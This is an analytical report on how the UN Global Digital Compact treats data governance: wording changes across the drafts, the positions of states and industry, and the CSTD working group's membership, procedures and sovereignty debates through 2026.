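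States dropped the word "international" a second time during the closed negotiations that followed. In the July draft, they still recognised an urgent need for "strengthened international data governance with the equal participation of all countries". In the adopted version, they recognise a need for stronger cooperation on data governance "at all levels", with "effective, equitable and meaningful participation" by all countries. "Equitable" is looser than "equal", which a small state could cite to demand the same standing as a large one. States had probably settled this wording by the fourth revision in late August. *Latest on GDC*, a mailing-list exchange involving Alexander (2024), mentions only two main changes in the following version, neither of them on data.

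The table compares the data sections, with "flows" meaning cross-border flows.

| Version | Objective | Flows | Benefits | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, April | "equitable international data governance" | Maximise flows; implement Data Free Flow with Trust | Benefits "currently unequally distributed" | "Intergovernmental multistakeholder process" on definitions and standards |
| First revision, 15 May | "responsible and equitable international data governance" | Enable data "to flow with trust" | Data divides can cause unequal benefits; data concentrated asymmetrically | General Assembly talks towards a "framework", starting in the 79th session |
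| Second revision, 26 June | "equitable and interoperable data governance" | Adds respect for "applicable legal frameworks" | Largely unchanged | General Assembly talks towards "arrangements", by the 81st session |
| Third revision, 11 July | "responsible, equitable and interoperable data governance approaches" | Adds "to mutual benefit" | Concentration sentence deleted; benefit-sharing becomes a possible subject for recommendations | CSTD working group, reporting to the General Assembly |
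| Final text, 22 September | Same as July | Same as July | Same as July | Same as July |

### The five parts of the adopted text

The data section of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* opens with privacy and security. States commit to a 2030 deadline for helping one another develop compatible national data laws and for letting people give and withdraw consent to the use of their data. They ask the UN system to help developing countries build the capacity for this.

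The next part deals with data exchanges and standards. States promise common definitions and standards for using data for public benefit, and acknowledge that gaps in data can cause benefits to be distributed unfairly. A third part covers data for development, mostly official statistics. States promise more funding for data and aim for a 50 per cent increase in the data available to monitor the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030. Meeting this target would not change who profits from a commercial platform's records.

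In the fourth part (paragraphs 46 and 47), states call cross-border data flows "a critical driver of the digital economy". They promise to identify mechanisms that let data "flow with trust within and between countries to mutual benefit", while respecting privacy safeguards and applicable legal frameworks. They also promise to consult on where national rules agree and differ, which should produce public knowledge and best practices.

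Both sides can use this wording to support their positions. An American company can cite the praise for data flows and the commitment to enable them. Kenya could answer that its power to require local processing is part of an applicable legal framework. The Compact has no rule for deciding between them, or for deciding what happens when two countries' laws conflict. It also leaves "trust" undefined. In its contribution, the United States linked trust to limits on government access to data, while the EU requires privacy protection before personal data leave its territory. "Mutual benefit" implies that the country supplying the data should gain something, but the Compact sets no minimum and does not say who must provide the benefit. The Compact does not include the Group's word "orderly".

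### Paragraphs 48 and 49

The fifth part, on interoperable data governance, sets out the only new process in the data section. In paragraph 48, the General Assembly asks the CSTD to set up a working group for a "comprehensive and inclusive multi-stakeholder dialogue" on data governance as it relates to development. It encourages the Working Group to report to the Assembly by the 81st session, including on recommendations for "equitable and interoperable data governance arrangements".

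The recommendations may cover four subjects:

- fundamental principles of data governance at all levels;
- proposals to help data systems work together, whether national, regional or international;
- "considerations of sharing the benefits of data";
- options for making data flows safe and trusted, including those across borders.

The Working Group can offer "proposals" on interoperability and "options" on data flows, but only "considerations" on benefit-sharing. It could therefore discuss benefit-sharing without recommending a fund, a levy or any other way to pay for it. The word "may" also makes all four subjects optional. The secretariat treats them as optional in UNCTAD's *Overview of data governance principles* (2025), which describes them as areas where the Working Group "may want to" propose recommendations. Common standards of data governance, which the Assembly could have negotiated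 under the first two revisions, are no longer on the list.

In paragraph 49, states say they will continue discussions in the United Nations, building on the Working Group's outcomes, and pursue "common understandings" on data governance. For the Group, this keeps the subject at the UN after the Working Group reports. But states do not promise to negotiate, and common understandings need not be rules, so the EU can accept continued discussion without dropping its objection to an intergovernmental framework.

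The Group got benefit-sharing onto the agenda of a UN body. It also secured a report to an assembly where developing countries have the majority, and a reference to mutual benefit. It did not get international rules or a central UN role in writing them. Its concern about monopolies appears elsewhere in the Compact, as a general principle on tackling concentrations of technological capacity and market power. The United States, the EU and business groups secured support for trusted data flows and a dialogue that includes non-state participants, but lost the promise to implement Data Free Flow with Trust. China could accept the reference to applicable legal frameworks without changing its export controls.

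The Compact is not legally binding. It is an annex to a General Assembly resolution, and such resolutions are recommendations to governments, even where the text reads "we commit". A country can block every data transfer or refuse to share any benefits without breaching a legal obligation under the Compact. The request to the CSTD has more practical force because it gives a UN body a task and a reporting deadline.

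### Reactions to the adopted text

Uganda's prime minister, Robinah Nabbanja, spoke for the Group when the Assembly adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024. According to the transcript in the South Centre's *Statement of the Group of 77 and China on the Pact* (2024), she said members had agreed "to initiate an inclusive process towards international data governance arrangements". Paragraph 48 of the Compact calls the arrangements "equitable and interoperable" and omits the word "international". Her phrase is much closer to the second revision of the draft, under which the Assembly would have held the talks. In a passage on climate and the environment, she regretted that rich countries had not promised enough finance and technology, but she expressed no regret about data.

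CCIA (2024) presented the same paragraph quite differently on the same day. It said the Working Group would study how to support trustworthy cross-border data flows, which is only one of the four subjects, and did not mention benefit-sharing. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, welcomed a multistakeholder dialogue on data flows and the recognition that moving data is critical to trade. He regretted weaker language on human rights and internet shutdowns, and warned that governments might sideline other participants when implementing the Compact.

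Many civil society organisations had already objected to how states negotiated. In Derechos Digitales' *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024), organisations that had followed the talks from the beginning complained that the third revision was not public. The UN then went almost three months without consulting outsiders, until 22 August, according to DNSRF's *Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024). By then the co-facilitators had replaced the General Assembly talks with the Working Group. At the 22 August consultation, CCIA praised the "gradual, multistakeholder-led dialogue" on data.

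Bot Populi (2024), an online magazine that covers technology from a Global South perspective, criticised the fourth revision as a return to a failed free-market approach. It argued that market-led digitalisation had not spread growth to poorer people or regulated itself successfully. The data section partly supports this criticism, because states praise data flows plainly but commit only to possible "considerations" on sharing the income from data.

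Other organisations viewed the Compact more favourably. The Datasphere Initiative, a non-profit that works on data governance, considered it significant that the Compact covered data at all, because talks on data flows so often end in tension between countries. It also thought the planned Working Group gave international efforts a clear process. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data called agreement on the wider package "no small feat" at a time of weakening alliances, but accepted that critics could find it heavy on aspiration. These responses reasonably answer the charge that the Compact achieved nothing on data, but they do not address Bot Populi's complaint about who profits.

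Two coalitions of civil society organisations from the Global South were still making that complaint in July 2026, after the negotiations had ended. They argued that a "one-size-fits-all" policy on cross-border data flows would not bring equitable development, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026). They called for "development sovereignty" as a core principle, and for communities as well as governments to have a say over non-personal data.

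## The UN working group on data governance and later General Assembly texts, 2025–2026

The Compact set a subject and a deadline for the CSTD but did not settle who would take part. On 17 March 2025 the commission's bureau, the officers who manage its business, decided that the working group on data governance (the Working Group) would have 27 state members and 27 from outside government.

### Seats, officers and tracks

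Of the 27 states listed as members in UNCTAD's *Working group on data governance at all levels*, 17 belong to the Group of 77 and China. Seven are African (Burkina Faso, Cameroon, Djibouti, Egypt, The Gambia, Rwanda and Tanzania), five are Asian (China, India, Indonesia, Oman and the Philippines) and five are from Latin America and the Caribbean (Brazil, Colombia, Cuba, Ecuador and Peru). The other ten states are the United States, Canada, Japan, Switzerland and six EU members.

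The Group of 77 has no seat in the Working Group. Iraq, Uruguay and Kenya, which have chaired the Group of 77 in New York or Geneva since 2025, have no seats either, though any UN member can attend as an observer. When Brazil or Cuba takes a position in the Working Group, it does so as an individual state, and other members of the Group of 77 may disagree.

The non-state half consists of eight people from business, eight from civil society, seven academics and four from technical bodies. They include representatives of Microsoft, Alibaba, the German retailer Zalando, the Indian research organisation IT for Change, and Lawyers Hub Africa. All seven academics work in the United States, Europe or China. Every member takes part on an equal footing, and the Group's 17 states hold less than a third of the 54 seats. The Working Group decides by consensus, so even a majority would be of limited use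 to them.

Developing countries have more influence over how the work is organised. The first chair was Péter Major of Hungary. After his death, the bureau nominated Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota, Brazil's ambassador to the WTO, as interim chair. The vice-chairs are Muhammadou Kah of The Gambia, who represents the states, and Claire Melamed of the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, who represents the non-state members.

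In July 2025 the members divided the work into four tracks, matching the four subjects in paragraph 48 of the Compact. The chair and vice-chairs received more than 20 nominations for co-facilitators and chose one state and one non-state member for each track, according to Digital Watch's *UN CSTD WG on data governance*. All four states belong to the Group.

| Track | State | Non-state member | Contributions to the first synthesis |
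|---|---|---|---|
| Principles of data governance | Tanzania | Alejandro Saucedo, Zalando | 28 |
| Interoperability between data systems | Indonesia | Renata Ávila, Open Knowledge Foundation | 31 |
| Sharing the benefits of data | Brazil | Nick Ashton-Hart, APCO Worldwide | 23 |
| Safe, secure and trusted data flows | Ecuador | Wendy Hall, University of Southampton | 25 |

Co-facilitators write the questions and help draft the summaries, but they cannot decide what goes into the report. The track on benefits drew the fewest contributions, though the Group's 2023 statement was clearest on that subject.

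### The dispute over the terms of reference

The members needed two meetings to agree on their terms of reference. Carl Gahnberg, a member from the Internet Society, said many had hoped to finish in the first afternoon.

At the first meeting, on 1–2 May 2025, the United States argued that countries should manage data governance at the national level, consistent with state sovereignty. It wanted the Working Group to share information and build capacity rather than write universal principles or frameworks. It also refused to reaffirm the Sustainable Development Goals. UN CSTD's *Chair's Summary* (2025) records that three members of the Group, Brazil, Ecuador and Indonesia, defended the Compact's wording on the goals, equity and inclusion, as did three rich countries, Austria, Canada and Switzerland.

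The American argument is close to the one developing countries make for policy space, but the United States used it to oppose common principles, while the Group has asked for common rules since 2023. Nine months later, Washington told its diplomats to lobby against other countries' data sovereignty laws. The two American positions rest on opposite views of national authority over data, but both would leave technology companies with fewer rules to follow, the first at the UN and the second in national law.

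The Gambia wanted to go further than the Compact and, along with Anita Gurumurthy of IT for Change, asked for explicit references to data stewardship, sovereignty and remedies for unequal power. Anthony Wong, a business member, replied to the whole debate that the General Assembly had set the mandate in paragraph 48 and that the Working Group could not amend it. His argument counted against both the United States removing equity and The Gambia adding sovereignty.

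Some members were also reluctant to start substantive work before settling procedure. In late May the secretariat invited volunteers to write three background papers, including one on data and development under Kah. More than 20 people volunteered, but members objected to the order of work, and Major suspended the papers.

The members adopted the terms of reference at their second meeting, on 3–4 July. The two-page text, printed in UN CSTD's *Terms of Reference* (2025), defines the mandate only as the one "articulated in Paragraph 48" and mentions neither the Sustainable Development Goals nor sovereignty. Brazil and its allies kept the Compact's mandate intact, and the United States did not have to endorse the contested words again.

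### How the Working Group records disagreement

The United States had also insisted that members approve every published output by consensus, including summaries of dissent, which would have let any member keep an opponent's view out of the report. Austria, Switzerland and many others wanted a clause allowing the report to include differing views, and they largely got it.

Under the adopted rule, members first try to agree on the substance. If they cannot, they may agree on a description of their differences. If that fails too, the chair writes a "Chair's note" on the issue and circulates it for comment. The note must be balanced and may not describe any view as a majority or minority view. The terms do not require members to approve the note.

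Suppose Brazil proposed that platforms pay into a fund for the data they collect abroad, and the United States rejected the idea. The two could still agree on a paragraph that set out both positions. If the United States refused even that, the chair could describe the dispute in a note. The General Assembly would learn that some members wanted a fund, but not how many states had supported it.

Ashton-Hart called this a "modified consensus" at an online discussion in September 2025, summarised in Digital Watch's *Decoding the UN CSTD Working Group on Data Governance online series* (2025). He expected the report to be as interesting for its differences as for its agreements, because opposing views would appear beside the relevant subject rather than in an annex. The rule suits members with demands that others are likely to resist, but it also removes the Group's usual advantage of numbers at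 the UN.

### What members mean by sovereignty

Kah (2025), in *Progress Report by the Vice-Chair of the Working Group on Data Governance*, told the commission that 64 members and observers had sent in written contributions by November 2025. Four students at the Geneva Graduate Institute read the submissions to find out what people want when they invoke sovereignty. Bovarini, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of Data Governance for Development*, grouped the recurring themes into five interests and gave examples in footnotes. The last column of the table below lists the national governments in the Group that they cite.

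| Interest | What the claim is meant to achieve | Governments cited |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Protect critical data and infrastructure from foreign access, for example through localisation | Brazil, Cuba, The Gambia, Iran |
| Economic | Keep more of the value of domestic data, for example through taxes on digital services | Brazil, China, Cuba |
| Regulatory | Preserve policy space and resist foreign laws that reach into the country | Brazil, Cuba, The Gambia, Iran |
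| Community and social | Give communities, including Indigenous peoples, authority over data about them | Iran |
| Strategic | Build domestic capacity and reduce dependence over the long term | Brazil, The Gambia |

Brazil appears under four of the five headings. As examples of security interests, the students cite Brazil's two state-owned computing companies, Serpro and Dataprev, and The Gambia's government cloud policy. The EU, Hungary and Canada also appear under strategic interests, so concern about sovereignty extends beyond the Group's members.

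China appears only under economic interests, although national security is central to its own rules on data exports. This may reflect the method more than China's position. Bovarini and colleagues describe their footnotes as illustrative, not exhaustive, so a country's absence from a row proves little. They derived the categories from the submissions by their own judgement, and the categories overlap. Submissions were also voluntary, which favours governments with staff to spare. The Government of Brazil consulted several federal agencies for its separate 34-page paper to the CSTD, *Contribution by Brazil to the CSTD 2026-2027 priority theme* (2026).

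At the first meeting, The Gambia proposed a section of the report on "data sovereignty and self-determination", with others on infrastructure gaps and finance, thus linking authority over data to the money and equipment needed to use it. On a panel in August 2026, Cristiane Rauen, an official of Brazil's industry ministry, described data as one link in a chain on which national sovereignty depends. According to *The Data Trilemma*, an account of the panel by the Brazilian digital-rights organisation Data Privacy Brasil, Rauen said that 86 per cent of the country's industrial data goes unused, against 70 per cent worldwide. She presented a plan for data exchanges where companies could sell non-personal data. Her version of sovereignty is mostly about getting Brazilian firms to use Brazilian data.

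Civil society speakers on the same panel were less convinced. Jamila Venturini of Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital-rights group, said that governments in the Global South treat sovereignty mainly as a way into the digital economy, and sometimes weaken data protection to get there. This can give the state more authority over data and its citizens less. Latin American social movements, by contrast, have used "sovereignty" since the 1990s to mean the right of peoples to decide how they produce and live.

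### Whether sovereignty conflicts with data flows

Bovarini and colleagues argue that sovereignty and cross-border data flows are not a simple trade-off. In their example, a foreign platform, its local users and the state all claim authority over the same data. The platform wants to make money, the users want privacy, and the state wants to regulate. Without coordination, the state may impose localisation or the platform may end up controlling everything. Shared technical standards, common definitions, cooperation between institutions and mutual legal recognition can let all three pursue their interests while data still move across borders.

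The argument is persuasive for privacy, since regulators in Kenya and Ireland can both protect the same clinic record without either losing anything. It is weaker for income, because tax and licence fees reduce what a platform keeps. Common standards may make the payment easier to calculate, but someone still has to decide its size. The students accept that results depend on who has power and on how governments design the arrangements.

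In its comments on the Working Group's draft report, Data Privacy Brasil, an observer, asked the members to distinguish data sovereignty from data localisation. It defined sovereignty as the capacity of states, communities and institutions to set and enforce safeguards and to take part in the data economy. It gave the example of Pix, the Brazilian central bank's instant payment system, which runs on open standards under national control. It also recommended wider use of adequacy decisions, the EU's main route for data transfers. A leading member of the Group of 77 now uses this route, because Brazil and the EU recently recognised each other's data protection as comparable.

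The South Centre defends localisation more directly. In a contribution for a CSTD panel on 6 November 2026, it wrote that countries exercising "their sovereign rights over data" need policy space to regulate flows, including through localisation, to protect privacy, security and the local economy and to guard against commercial extraction (South Centre, 2026). It also supports "mandatory beneficiation", a term from mining for processing a raw material before export. The think tank accepts interoperable standards and mutual recognition, subject to national rules. It does not speak for the Group, which did not ask for localisation in 2023.

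At the August panel, Marília Maciel of the Diplo Foundation, a training and research body for diplomats, had been less optimistic about localisation. She said local data centres can help a country enforce its laws and boost its digital economy, but cannot guarantee sovereignty or development. American law can reach data held in Brazil, and most of the value comes from algorithms and platforms rather than data centres.

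### From the first syntheses to a draft report

In September 2025 the secretariat summarised the first contributions to each track. Members treated these papers as living documents, so they show the range of opinion rather than an agreement.

Contributors wanted benefits defined broadly to include social, cultural, environmental and rights-based gains as well as money. They also asked for more research on how the gains from data are distributed. A broad definition makes consensus easier because a country can share health statistics or open its software without paying anyone. For the same reason, governments could agree on benefit-sharing without affecting platforms' income.

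On data flows, contributors listed existing tools, such as the GDPR's transfer rules, the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum's privacy system and trade agreements that limit data localisation. They said developing countries face conflicting regulations, weak infrastructure, staff shortages and unequal power, which can make data flows extractive. The paper on interoperability warned that connecting systems could lower privacy standards or strengthen dominant companies, but described ways for countries to cooperate without fully harmonising their laws.

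The working group began work on the report itself in 2026. Its fifth meeting, on 2–3 March, was mainly about the report's outline, according to Digital Watch's *Fifth meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance*. UNCTAD's *6th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance* lists a complete first version, the zero draft, on the agenda for 18–19 June.

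In its comments on the zero draft, Data Privacy Brasil asked for enforceable safeguards where it feared the members would stop at general commitments. On benefits, it recommended data cooperatives and commons that communities would help to run.

The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, which Melamed represents, concentrated on AI. The zero draft links AI to data governance because AI systems depend on the quality and origin of data. The Partnership's brief proposes settling licences and payment by the time data enter AI training. A trained model can retain information from the data, and withdrawing or correcting that information is difficult. The brief also includes the people who label training data, many of them on short contracts in poorer countries, among those who should benefit. It favours common technical standards for data flows but warns that uniform rules could deepen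 existing inequalities.

These proposals are more specific than anything the Group has put forward on payment. To show why they might matter, the South Centre cited a $1.5 billion settlement that an American judge approved in July 2026 between the AI company Anthropic and authors who had sued over the use of their work in training. It noted that rightsholders in developing countries cannot easily obtain similar remedies. The case concerned copyright, however, and offers little guidance on traffic records or other data without an author.

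UN officials do not expect a single set of rules. In UNCTAD's *Data is the new natural resource. Who decides how it's used?*, Isabel de Sola Criado of the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies said governments, companies and civil society were moving "towards a convergent position" on sharing data with safeguards. She said the aim was to make progress with what works. The Group had asked for international rules in February 2024.

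### The deadline and the General Assembly

The Working Group has taken longer than its organisers planned. An early draft of its terms of reference, UN CSTD's *ToR of the CSTD WG on Data Governance* (2025), set a limit of five meetings, with a report due to the commission in April 2026 and to the General Assembly before 10 September. In November 2025 Kah still expected to meet the April date, but the members did not have a full draft of the report to discuss until June.

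They had already asked the secretariat whether they could deliver the report later in the Assembly's 81st session, which runs from September 2026 to September 2027. The schedule appears to allow this. UNCTAD scheduled a seventh meeting for 8–9 September 2026 and an eighth for 4–5 November (*8th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance*), both to prepare the report. A report that goes through the commission's annual meeting in 2027 would still arrive within the session. Until the members adopt a text, the zero draft does not commit any of them on data flows or benefit-sharing.

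The final report may also be short. Ávila recalled a limit of under 30 pages, and Ashton-Hart thought the Working Group could suggest directions for a next stage without settling every subject. The commission has chosen data governance as its priority theme for 2026–2027, under the title "From Asymmetry to Equitable Stewardship". The idea of asymmetry had been in the Compact's draft until July 2024, when the co-facilitators deleted the sentence on asymmetric concentrations of data.

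Other UN negotiations have so far added little on data. In December 2025, the General Assembly held its twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS+20). Three months earlier, Gahnberg had noted that the review process mentioned only that the Working Group existed, though he saw room for closer links later.

The Group's unity in Assembly votes depends on the subject. In 2025 a resolution on information technology for development passed in committee by 174 votes to 2, with 1 abstention, so almost all of the Group's members must have supported it. On 25 November 2026 a draft on AI governance passed by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). More than 50 of the Group's members therefore did not vote for it.

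Governments are due to review the whole Compact during the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. If the Working Group reports in mid-2027, governments will have only a few months to decide whether its recommendations should lead to negotiations or further dialogue.
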